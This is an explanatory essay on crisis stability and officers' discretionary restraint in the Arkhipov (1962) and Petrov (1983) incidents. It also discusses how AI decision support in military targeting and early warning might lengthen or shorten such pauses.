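# Individual restraint in military crises and the effect of AI decision support

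## Crisis stability, officers' discretion and AI decision support

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that waiting will be fatal. American strategists outlined the idea in the late 1950s with the Soviet Union in mind, but it applies to any pair of armed rivals. It also bears on what happens when an officer faced with an alarm, an order or an angry opponent a few metres away does not act at once. Officers have held back in this way during several crises between nuclear-armed states. Since about 2020, armed forces have begun using artificial intelligence to process sensor data before it reaches officers, which may change how long they wait and what they believe while waiting.

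### Why waiting can look dangerous

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, and so see shooting first as self-defence.

Schelling illustrates the problem with numbers. If neither side attacks, each scores 1. If both attack, each scores 0. A side that attacks alone scores 0.5, and its victim loses 0.5. Peace is the best result for both, so two sides that are sure of each other will wait. If one side thinks the other will attack with probability p, its expected score is (1 − p) − 0.5p for waiting and 0.5(1 − p) for attacking, so waiting is better only while p is below one half. If new weapons make a surprise attack more damaging, so that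 the victim loses 2 instead of 0.5, the threshold falls to one in five. A suspicion that was tolerable before now justifies an attack, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

Suspicions may also compound. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen between two perfectly rational players or only if they panicked. One way to model it is to list the chance that the enemy really wants to attack, the chance that the enemy thinks we do, the chance that the enemy thinks we think so, and so on, and then calculate the chance that at least one of these sets off a war. Three such suspicions of 10 per cent each give a 27 per cent chance. Schelling was dissatisfied with this formula because every further term is a separate guess and nobody can keep many of them in mind, so he looked for models in which each side's expectations depend on the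 other's.

"Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," wrote Schelling (1960) in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, and his practical conclusion was that leaders need time to decide. If a country loses nothing by striking an hour later, its leaders can use the hour to find out whether the alarm is real, and an enemy who knows this can relax a little too. Forces that would survive an attack give leaders that hour. Bombers kept in the air may have more accidents than bombers on the ground and still make accidental war less likely, because their owner need not rush. A commander whose force must launch within fifteen minutes of a warning is in a much worse position, and Schelling foresaw that the person in charge might prove "too indecisive, or too wise" to keep up with a computer. Whether an officer's hesitation is judged indecisive or wise depends on whether the missiles were real.

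Governments do not always want stability, however. The historian Francis Gavin points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that strategists never agreed on a definition of it, and that Schelling was at the same time recommending something close to its opposite. In 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear use over Berlin should aim to raise the enemy's sense of risk rather than to win the battle. Brinkmanship of this kind means deliberately letting a situation slip partly out of control, so an officer who calms things down may be undoing what the government intended.

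Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it is inadvertent when no leader intended it. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) divides the unintended cases further. Sometimes a commander deliberately takes an action without realising that it crosses a line the opponent cares about, and the opponent will probably assume that the crossing was deliberate too. Other cases are true accidents, such as a bomb that malfunctions and hits the wrong target, or a soldier who fires against orders. Escalation can also build up from steps that each look minor, as when General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Yalu River brought China into the Korean War in late 1950.

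### Always, never, and the officer in between

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate order arrives and must never go off otherwise. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. A coded lock that stops a thief from arming a warhead can also stop a loyal crew if their capital has been destroyed and cannot send the code. A failure of "always" can also invite attack, because an enemy who thinks a first strike would keep the arsenal from being used has a reason to strike early.

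One answer is pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate commander authority in advance to use a weapon. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe how President Eisenhower's 1957 instructions let the American armed forces use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing and lets forces respond even if an enemy kills the president or cuts the telephone lines. But the commander must hold everything needed for a launch, so an unauthorised order would look genuine to everyone further down. Feaver and Geers find the case stronger for defensive weapons such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, which are useful only for a very short time and would have exploded mostly in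 American and Canadian airspace.

This is an extreme form of the discretion that officers ordinarily have. For centuries naval captains sailed with written instructions because they and their superiors could not consult each other once the ship was over the horizon. Better communications have removed only part of the need for discretion, because the person on the spot can still see things that headquarters cannot, and sometimes there is no time to ask. Rules of engagement, the orders that say when, where and with what weapons soldiers may use force, leave room for judgment because no staff officer can foresee every case. Tightening them does not always work. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which subordinates who find a restriction unworkable invent ways around it that their superiors do not know about.

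An officer who wants to fight has the same room for judgment. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Schelling's general concern is that a person acting on delegated authority cannot necessarily reproduce the decision that a president or cabinet would have reached. That person may be more cautious than they would have been, or less. Even so, Feaver told the senators that engineers could have taken people out of the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of strategic leaders has understood this would be foolhardy. People add risks, but they can also catch some of the risks that the equipment creates.

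### Four kinds of pause

A discretionary pause is a delay or refusal by someone who could have passed on an alarm, fired or advanced, and who had no orders to wait. Stories about officers who "said no" tend to conflate four different acts.

Doubting an alarm is a judgment about facts. The officer thinks the sensor is wrong and declines to report an attack, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983 after a missile warning from the Soviet early-warning system. This takes knowledge of the equipment and, ideally, a second source to check the alarm against. It doesn't have to involve disagreeing with a superior.

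An officer can withhold consent where more than one person has to agree before a weapon fires. The officer may well believe that an attack is under way and still not agree to a counterattack. Vasily Arkhipov, aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in October 1962, is the usual example.

An officer who refuses or softens an order is in conflict with a superior, though not always openly. The officer can ask for confirmation, report that conditions are unsuitable, or carry out the order on a smaller scale than the superior intended. American forces train their members to refuse illegal orders, but an order to advance or to bomb is usually legal, so an officer who softens one usually can't defend the decision on the grounds that the order was illegal.

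Some soldiers keep to a rule against force while someone provokes them. Their superiors wrote the rule beforehand, and the soldiers contribute by continuing to obey it while frightened, furious or hurt. This is a borderline case under the definition, since in a sense the soldiers did have an order to wait, and part of the credit belongs to whoever drafted the rule.

Better radar helps an officer who doubts an alarm but not one who has a clear view of the enemy and an order to attack, so the two situations need different remedies.

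All four also look better in hindsight. An officer who failed to pass on a true warning would have a very different reputation from Petrov's. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier Chatham House research which found that human judgment has frequently averted nuclear incidents, but it also describes how people in a crisis fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling. A feeling that a warning is false is no more reliable in itself than a feeling that it is true.

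### From sensor to screen

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a person an identification, target or course of action to accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the simple example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and which always produces the same answer from the same inputs. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can handle much messier material, but their users often cannot follow how the system produced an output.

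*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical strike. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about troop movements. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software matches available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only weapons already on station. The software returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Some systems also handle steps after a person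 approves a strike. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, automatically passes target details and firing orders to artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*.

Decision support recommends an action and keeps a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve the action before a system carries it out. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. American policy relies heavily on this distinction. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the presumption behind this exclusion is flawed, because the software has shaped the choice before the commander sees it, and a commander short of time can hardly verify the recommended targets independently. Nadibaidze and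 colleagues are wary of the word "support" for a similar reason, because it implies that the software strengthens the human decision-maker.

### How the software could weaken or strengthen a pause

Speed is the most obvious threat to a pause for thought. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Commanders could in principle spend the time saved on thinking, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that faster cycles will leave less time for deliberation. One reason is that a government that fears a surprise attack and believes its opponent decides in minutes will not feel free to take an hour. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that people under intense time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and make worse decisions.

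Software can also remove the person who would have paused, who may not be the person who gives final approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Few of the 2,000 can have had any say over firing, but some were presumably in a position to notice that a target looked odd and mention it. The comparison concerns conventional targeting and does not show that anyone has reduced the number of people involved in nuclear launch.

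A third effect is on what the officer believes. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people make more of these errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. Doubt therefore helps only when the machine is wrong, and the officer has to judge when that is. In the paper's own experiment, West Point cadets were better at judging when to trust the machine than members of the public.

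Finally, a recommendation may make refusal harder to justify. Overruling a ranked list with a confidence figure and a stored record is harder to defend than disagreeing with a colleague's hunch, especially if the target later turns out to have been genuine. Procedure can add to the pressure. Kahn and colleagues mention the possibility of standing instructions to carry out the algorithm's recommendation without thinking critically about it. The evidence that recommendations make refusal harder to justify is thin, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are equal. That should protect an officer who waits, though it is unclear whether a board of inquiry would judge as those subjects did.

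Despite these dangers, AI decision support has two possible benefits, the first of which is faster checking. If software can compare a warning with other radars and satellites in seconds, the officer keeps most of the available minutes for judgment. Feaver ranked systems that give decision-makers more time among the wisest expenditures a government can make. The size of this benefit depends on what the software has to predict. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software has a fair chance of telling a missile from a meteor because physics constrains the missile's path, but no amount of data will remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

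The other gain is fewer false alarms, but this also makes it riskier for officers to assume that an alarm is false. In an invented example, a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the warning system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. About 99 alarms in 100 are then false, so an officer who disbelieves all of them is nearly always right. If false alarms become a hundred times rarer, there are far fewer nights on which a mistake could start a war, but each alarm is as likely to be real as false. An officer who still disbelieved every alarm would be wrong half the time, and one who faced a rare false alarm would have had little practice in doubting the system. Developers will struggle to measure such error rates in advance, since, as *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, there have been very few nuclear crises from which a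 system could learn.

Better sensors may also frighten the other side. A satellite network that can confirm a mobile missile has not been fired also shows where the missile is. According to the same essay, AI-assisted surveillance combined with precise conventional weapons could put mobile missiles and submarines at some additional risk. In Schelling's terms, the victim of a first strike would then stand to lose more, so attacking would look prudent at a lower level of suspicion.

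## The Soviet submarine B-59, October 1962

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that the Soviet Union sent to Cuba in the autumn of 1962. They left the Kola Peninsula, in the Arctic, on 1 October to set up a base at the port of Mariel. Three weeks later President Kennedy revealed that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Each submarine carried one nuclear torpedo among its conventional ones, and the American crews hunting them did not know this. On 27 October, the day Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the US Navy trapped B-59 south-west of Bermuda. An officer aboard said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

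Savitsky did not fire the nuclear torpedo. Most retellings credit Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who was aboard B-59. Many add that the rules required three officers to agree and that Arkhipov alone refused. There is good evidence that the boat was in a dangerous state that evening, but much weaker evidence that the vote took place.

### The chase

The submarines were built for cold seas. In the Sargasso Sea, the temperature inside B-59 reached 45 to 50°C, and 60°C near the engines, according to *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Salt had blocked the coolers of the diesel engines, and the electric compressors had broken down. The diesels needed air, so the boat had to surface, or at least raise a snorkel, to recharge the batteries that drove it under water. American patrol aircraft made this very difficult. By 27 October the batteries were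 almost flat, the carbon dioxide was close to a deadly level, and the duty officers were fainting one after another.

Savitsky also knew very little about what was happening on the surface. Moscow's scheduled broadcast to its submarines went out at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon near Cuba. Drent (2003) explains in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* that a captain had to bring the boat close to the surface in daylight and raise an antenna to receive it. Aleksei Dubivko, who commanded the submarine B-36, recalls that it transmitted one report to naval headquarters 48 times before anyone answered (*In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*). The crews followed the crisis mostly by listening to American radio.

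To prevent a misunderstanding, the US Navy set out a signalling procedure in a message of 24 October. A ship would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and a submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. The State Department passed this to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later told interviewers that it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington that has collected most of the evidence on the episode. Drent writes that Moscow did relay the procedure and that Savitsky had received it. The source for the relay is a book in which Peter Huchthausen, a retired American naval officer, mixed interviews with imagined dialogue. Nobody has published the Soviet signal log that could settle the matter. Even if Moscow had sent the message on time, a submarine hiding from aircraft at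 four in the afternoon could not have used it.

An aircraft from the carrier *Randolph* detected B-59 in darkness and rain early on 27 October. Other aircraft followed it with floating microphones and dropped signalling charges. Helicopters and three destroyers joined them in the afternoon. For about four hours, the destroyers tracked B-59 with sonar and dropped charges of their own.

Some of the charges were probably more frightening than the planners had intended. At a conference in Havana in 2002, John Peterson, who had served on one of the destroyers, said the sailors were frustrated with dropping firecrackers. They packed grenades into the cardboard tubes from toilet rolls, so that the grenades would go off only when the cardboard had fallen apart hundreds of metres down, right beside the submarine. At the same table, Orlov compared being inside the submarine to sitting in an oil drum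 while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. The Cold War International History Project (2024) reports both accounts. The sailors' workaround is a small example of Feaver's paradox of control. Kennedy had worried about the charges on 24 October, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described them as practice devices the size of hand grenades.

### What Orlov and Arkhipov said

Orlov was a 25-year-old lieutenant who led the boat's nine radio-intercept specialists. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi drew on Orlov's story for a newspaper article in 1995 and published it at length in 2002. In this account, the crisis comes while B-59 is still under water. An explosion stronger than the others shakes the boat, and the men think they are about to die. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, summons the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and orders him to assemble it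 for battle. He shouts, "Maybe the war has already started up there," and then, "We will die, but we will sink them all." But he controls his anger, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decides to surface.

Arkhipov is known to have described the evening in public only once, at a conference in Moscow. In that talk, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997), he passed quickly over the hours under water and placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. Destroyers surrounded the submarine when it came up. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure where the officers stood, and shone searchlights on it. Arkhipov said that the aircraft also fired more than 300 cannon shells. One to three seconds before the first burst, the lights blinded the men on the bridge so badly that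 their eyes hurt, and for a moment Savitsky, the captain, could neither give an order nor understand what was happening. When his sight came back, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat.

Arkhipov then told the audience that without the blinding, the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive at the first shots. Once the boat was submerged, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or beside it. "That is war," Arkhipov said. A dive would have cut the officers off from the only evidence that could have shown them their mistake.

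In his talk, Arkhipov does not mention Savitsky's order or his own part in the evening. He uses the word "nuclear" only when attacking the headline of Mozgovoi's 1995 article, which he considered a vile attempt to defame the Soviet navy's leaders. That view makes his admission that the captain might have dived and treated the incident as war more believable, since the admission did not help the navy's reputation. It also makes his silence about the torpedo poor evidence that nobody gave the order.

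Ryurik Ketov, who commanded B-4, another of the four submarines, described Arkhipov's hypothetical case as something that had happened. He told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky, on the tower, thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for torpedo number one, the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published a summary of the interview, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

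However, Ketov was on B-4, in a different part of the ocean, so he must have heard the story from somebody else. The Archive lists two more members of B-59's crew, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, whose recollections support the claim that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo. But neither they nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower.

Gary Slaughter, an ensign on the American destroyer *Cony* who exchanged messages with the submarine by flashing light, describes something similar. In Task & Purpose's *A Soviet Nuclear Torpedo, An American Destroyer, And The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he recalls that B-59 surfaced at nine in the evening and that about an hour of uneasy quiet followed. Then a Neptune patrol aircraft flew over and dropped incendiary devices to light the scene for its cameras. Savitsky turned the submarine to point its forward torpedo tubes at *Cony*. Slaughter's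 captain told him to apologise, and after the apology Savitsky turned away.

These accounts agree that Savitsky believed, at least briefly, that a war had started. They differ about where he was, what caused the alarm and how far the order got. In Orlov's version, Savitsky gives the order under water after an explosion, and it reaches the torpedo officer. In Ketov's, he gives it on the tower after a flash, and it goes no further. Savitsky may have called for the weapon twice in one evening, or men who had heard the story from shipmates may have changed where it happened. The Archive treats the testimonies as confirming each other, but their sequences of events are hard to reconcile.

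### What the records can settle

American deck logs and cables show when aircraft and destroyers found B-59, that they dropped charges, that the submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October, and that it slipped away underwater two days later. Drent doubts Arkhipov's claim that the submarine was fired on, because the carrier's Tracker aircraft had no machine guns and their crews reported lights and photography but no shooting. The flashes that Slaughter remembers could easily have looked like gunfire to men who had just come up from a dark, stifling hull.

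Slaughter's memory is also doubtful on one point. He describes sending bread and cigarettes across to the Russians on a line, but the same story appears in Huchthausen's book. Drent found nothing about it in *Cony*'s log and thinks it is almost certainly apocryphal.

No American record can show what Savitsky said inside the submarine, and the known Soviet records don't show it either. In December 1962 the commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow that mentioned no incident on B-59. The Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the draft. The officers had good reason to keep quiet, since they were already in trouble for letting the Americans see them. Reporting that a captain had lost his temper and called for a nuclear weapon would probably have made things worse. Marshal Grechko, who heard their reports at the defence ministry, could not understand why a submarine had to surface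 to charge its batteries. Dubivko learned the next day that Grechko had said he would rather have sunk than surfaced.

Savitsky died before Mozgovoi could interview him, and Russia has not opened the main files on the deployment. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), which published the American documents, calls Orlov's description of the order controversial and reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. Ten years later, Ketov, one of those commanders, said in an interview that Savitsky did call for the torpedo. Savitsky therefore probably gave the order, but the evidence is memories recorded more than thirty years after the event.

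### Who could authorise the torpedo

There are two versions of the captains' orders. Mozgovoi describes written orders that let a captain use conventional torpedoes only on the order of the head of the navy, and the nuclear torpedo only on the direct order of the defence minister. The Associated Press report *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (Isachenkov, 2002) summarises the rule in the same way. Arkhipov quoted a slightly looser text for conventional weapons, which also allowed a captain to use them if the submarine came under armed attack. He did not quote any rule for the nuclear torpedo.

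The other version is oral. In a passage quoted in Brent Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, Ketov recalled that Vice-Admiral Rassokha told the captains before they sailed to write down three cases in which they should use the nuclear torpedo: if the enemy holed the hull under water, if it was holed on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. Rassokha then advised them to fire the nuclear weapon first and work out afterwards what to do next. Drent finds a similar story in Huchthausen's book less credible than the written rule, partly because it appears there as invented dialogue. But Ketov was one of the captains, and Rassokha may well have said something at the quayside that differed from the written orders in the sealed envelopes.

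Under the written rule, Savitsky had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo, but under Rassokha's advice he had limited pre-delegated authority to fire it if the hull was holed. None of the witnesses mentions a hole. According to a press report from the Havana conference, in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Arkhipov told Savitsky that the hull had not ruptured and so the condition for firing had not been met. But the remark is missing from Orlov's published recollections and from Arkhipov's own talk, so a reporter or speaker may have reconstructed it.

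The popular claim goes further. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, a launch from any of the other three boats required the agreement of the captain and the political officer, but on B-59 it also required Arkhipov's because of his position, and he alone opposed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, likewise describes three votes, held by Savitsky, Arkhipov and Maslennikov. Savranskaya, who knows the Russian witnesses well, has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to fire.

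However, no published Soviet order contains such a rule, and the rule fits neither version of the captains' instructions. None of the main witnesses describes a vote. Orlov names the same three men, but in his account the captain consults the other two after calming down, as a captain might in any difficult situation. Later writers may have described this conversation as a required procedure.

There is better evidence for another check, the special officer who travelled with each nuclear torpedo. He slept beside it and, according to Stricker, was the only person with the keys. The torpedo was not fully ready for use until he had prepared it. On B-130, another of the four submarines, the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The special officer objected that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later told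 his subordinates that he had only wanted to impress the political officer and had no intention of firing, "because we would go up with it if we did." Burr and Blanton take this story from Huchthausen, so it needs the same caution as the rest of that book. If it is right, a captain needed at least one other man's cooperation, and that man could cite a rule if he objected. Modern systems that require two people to act together use the same idea.

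### Why Arkhipov was aboard

The brigade's staff officers sailed in different submarines. Its commander, Vitaly Agafonov, travelled in Ketov's B-4, its chief of staff, Arkhipov, in B-59, and a staff engineer in Dubivko's B-36. This arrangement put a senior officer aboard B-59 in addition to its captain, but the staff were moving to a new base, and nothing suggests that anyone placed Arkhipov there to watch over the torpedo. Nor could anyone have known which of the four boats would face the worst situation. Chance had already affected who led the brigade. Agafonov took over about a week before departure, when the original commander "fell ill", a phrase Dubivko put in sceptical quotation marks.

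Arkhipov's rank gave him influence over Savitsky but not clear authority. Both were captains of the second rank. Arkhipov held the higher post in the brigade, while Savitsky commanded the boat, and Drent describes the two as sharing command. A junior officer would have found it much harder to call Savitsky back. It also helped that Arkhipov was within earshot, since an order from an admiral in Moscow could not have arrived in time. None of the witnesses describes their relationship, so it is harder to say whether Savitsky particularly trusted Arkhipov. In Orlov's account, Savitsky did turn to him for advice.

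### What kind of pause it was

Arkhipov is the usual example of an officer who withholds consent. That description fits if the three-officer rule existed. If Ketov's story is correct, Arkhipov acted more like an officer who doubts an alarm. He looked at the aircraft, decided that it was not attacking, and told the captain so. Under water, with no view of the ships, he could not have corrected the captain this way. He could only have argued that they did not know whether a war had begun, or that their orders did not allow them to fire.

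The officers also had more time under water than on the tower. The failing batteries and foul air were forcing a decision, but nobody had given Savitsky a deadline, and assembling the torpedo would have taken long enough for the officers to talk. They could also surface, though that would be humiliating. On the tower they had only seconds, and the two delays that gave them longer were not part of any procedure. Plokhy, writing in the Big Issue, attributes the extra moments to "dumb luck", because the signalman's searchlight had stuck in the hatch. In his own talk, Arkhipov gives the blinding light a similar role, since it stopped Savitsky from ordering a dive before anyone could see where the shots were going.

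Savitsky did not know whether war had broken out, what the explosive charges meant, or whether the aircraft was attacking. The officers could work out only the last of these for themselves, and only because they were on the surface. *Cony*'s signal lamp also helped. In Plokhy's account, Arkhipov cancelled the order when he saw the Americans signal an apology. The Americans did not know that the captain they were apologising to had a nuclear weapon.

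Orlov later told Savranskaya that he considered an accident involving exhausted men and failing equipment a greater danger than unauthorised use. Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who studied the naval side of the crisis, agreed, and pointed out that Soviet and American warships had both launched torpedoes by mistake in later years. Individual restraint can do little to prevent an accidental launch. Burr and Blanton expected the United States to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear explosion among the destroyers, whatever its cause, and the American carriers already had nuclear depth charges on board.

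## The Soviet missile warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a command centre at Serpukhov-15, a closed military settlement about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. A red panel showed the word "launch", because a computer analysing satellite data had signalled that the United States had fired a missile. The system reported four more launches within minutes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that there was no attack.

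Unlike Arkhipov, who could see where the aircraft was shooting, Petrov had only the output of a machine and what he knew about it. The satellites' weaknesses are well documented, but accounts of what happened in the room come mostly from interviews Petrov gave after a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in the 1990s. The interviews are not always consistent.

### How the satellites looked for missiles

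An American missile would have taken roughly half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which left the leadership with 15 minutes of warning at most. A satellite that detected the launch itself might extend this to 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The Soviet Union built a satellite system called Oko, Russian for "eye", to gain this extra time.

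An infrared sensor can see a missile's hot exhaust from space. But sunlit clouds and snow are also bright in the infrared, and Oko's sensors could not pick out an exhaust plume with the Earth behind it. Its designers therefore had the satellites watch from positions where the American missile fields lay close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a climbing missile would soon appear against black space. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's engine burned out.

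Twice a day, each satellite travelled from 600 kilometres above the Earth out to almost 40,000 and back. It could watch the missile fields for about six hours out of every 24, so continuous cover required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch at once and sunlight would be unlikely to blind them all. In 1982 the system reached seven satellites, so on average fewer than two could watch at a time.

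The main telescope on each satellite had a mirror about 50 centimetres across. Smaller telescopes provided a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light, which operators on the ground could use as an additional check. The pictures went in real time to Serpukhov-15, where a computer classified each bright point as a missile or something else.

Only seven of the first 13 Oko satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The armed forces placed Oko on combat duty in 1982, although its satellites and software still had problems.

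### Sunlight on clouds

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Northern Europe was dark below it, and Montana, at the far edge of the visible Earth, was in daylight. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, the main American missile field, would have pointed at the Sun just as the siren went off.

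Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. At a very shallow angle, they can act more like mirrors and send a concentrated beam one way. Close to the autumn equinox, the Sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the beam went straight into the satellite's telescope. High clouds would have made the beam stronger because there was less air above them to absorb the light. The designers had chosen the shallow angle partly because they expected the long path through the air to dim reflected sunlight, but under these conditions the angle made the reflection much brighter. As the Sun moved, one cloud after another lit up, and the computer counted five launches.

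This explanation is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues call the clouds a guess, but it fits the timing very well. Podvig blames software that could not handle reflections properly. The two accounts are compatible, since the clouds could have reflected the light and the program failed to reject it. In 1984 the Soviet Union began stationing a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection that reached one satellite would probably miss the other.

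### What the duty officer was supposed to do

Petrov sat on a mezzanine above a hall with about 80 technicians and 40 officers, according to an interview the Sun Journal printed in 2004. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about whether to retaliate. Chatham House quotes this description of the chain of command from the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* contains the fullest account of the night.

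It is less clear how much judgment this left to Petrov. Forden and colleagues write that his centre had to validate a satellite warning before forwarding it. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile article from a Russian think tank, says that analysis was not part of his job. It says he had to report every alarm to the next headquarters, which would compare it with data from other sensors. The article relies on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general.

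In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said the decision was his, but he had to base it on the computer's readings. He said no rule limited how long he could think, though everyone knew that each second of delay left the leadership less time. He also told the Sun Journal that he had written the emergency procedure himself, so he must have known what it required.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov most often said that he doubted the warning because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would involve hundreds, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back.

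Petrov also distrusted the system. It was new, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer, according to Chatham House. He became more suspicious because the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. He told the BBC that a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that rating, and he was not sure that any signal could pass them all under the conditions that night.

The third reason was that nothing else confirmed the attack. The operators watching the satellites' pictures saw no missiles, though visibility was poor. Ground radar showed nothing either, as RFE/RL and Physics Today report.

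However, an empty radar screen cannot have been strong evidence of a false alarm at first. If radar gave 15 minutes' warning and satellites gave 30, missiles that had just left Montana would not have appeared on radar for about a quarter of an hour. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS, in an interview quoted by the PIR Center, that he telephoned two minutes after the alarm. His radar screen would have been empty then even in a real attack. The Soviet Union did have another type of radar, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and could in principle detect launches much earlier, but Podvig writes that it never worked well enough to matter. Petrov may have mixed up his reasons for the decision with evidence that reassured him later.

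The PIR Center accuses Petrov of contradicting himself about the operators, since he sometimes said the rules forbade him to use their information and sometimes said it helped him decide. Both statements can be true if, as he told the BBC, the operators reported seeing nothing and the rules required him to go by the computer anyway.

Petrov told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure the alarm was false, and later put the odds at 50-50. In *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), he adds a motive unrelated to the satellite data, which is that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Since he believed the odds were even, his decision to report a false alarm reflected which mistake he would rather make as well as his opinion of the sensor. If he was wrong, the first explosions would follow within half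 an hour, and his superiors would have lost part of that time because of his report.

Stanislav Petrov thought a different officer would have confirmed the attack. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey and that only he had a civilian education. The Sun Journal, however, describes him as a military engineer trained in Kiev. He was on shift only because a colleague had fallen ill.

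### Silence or a telephone call

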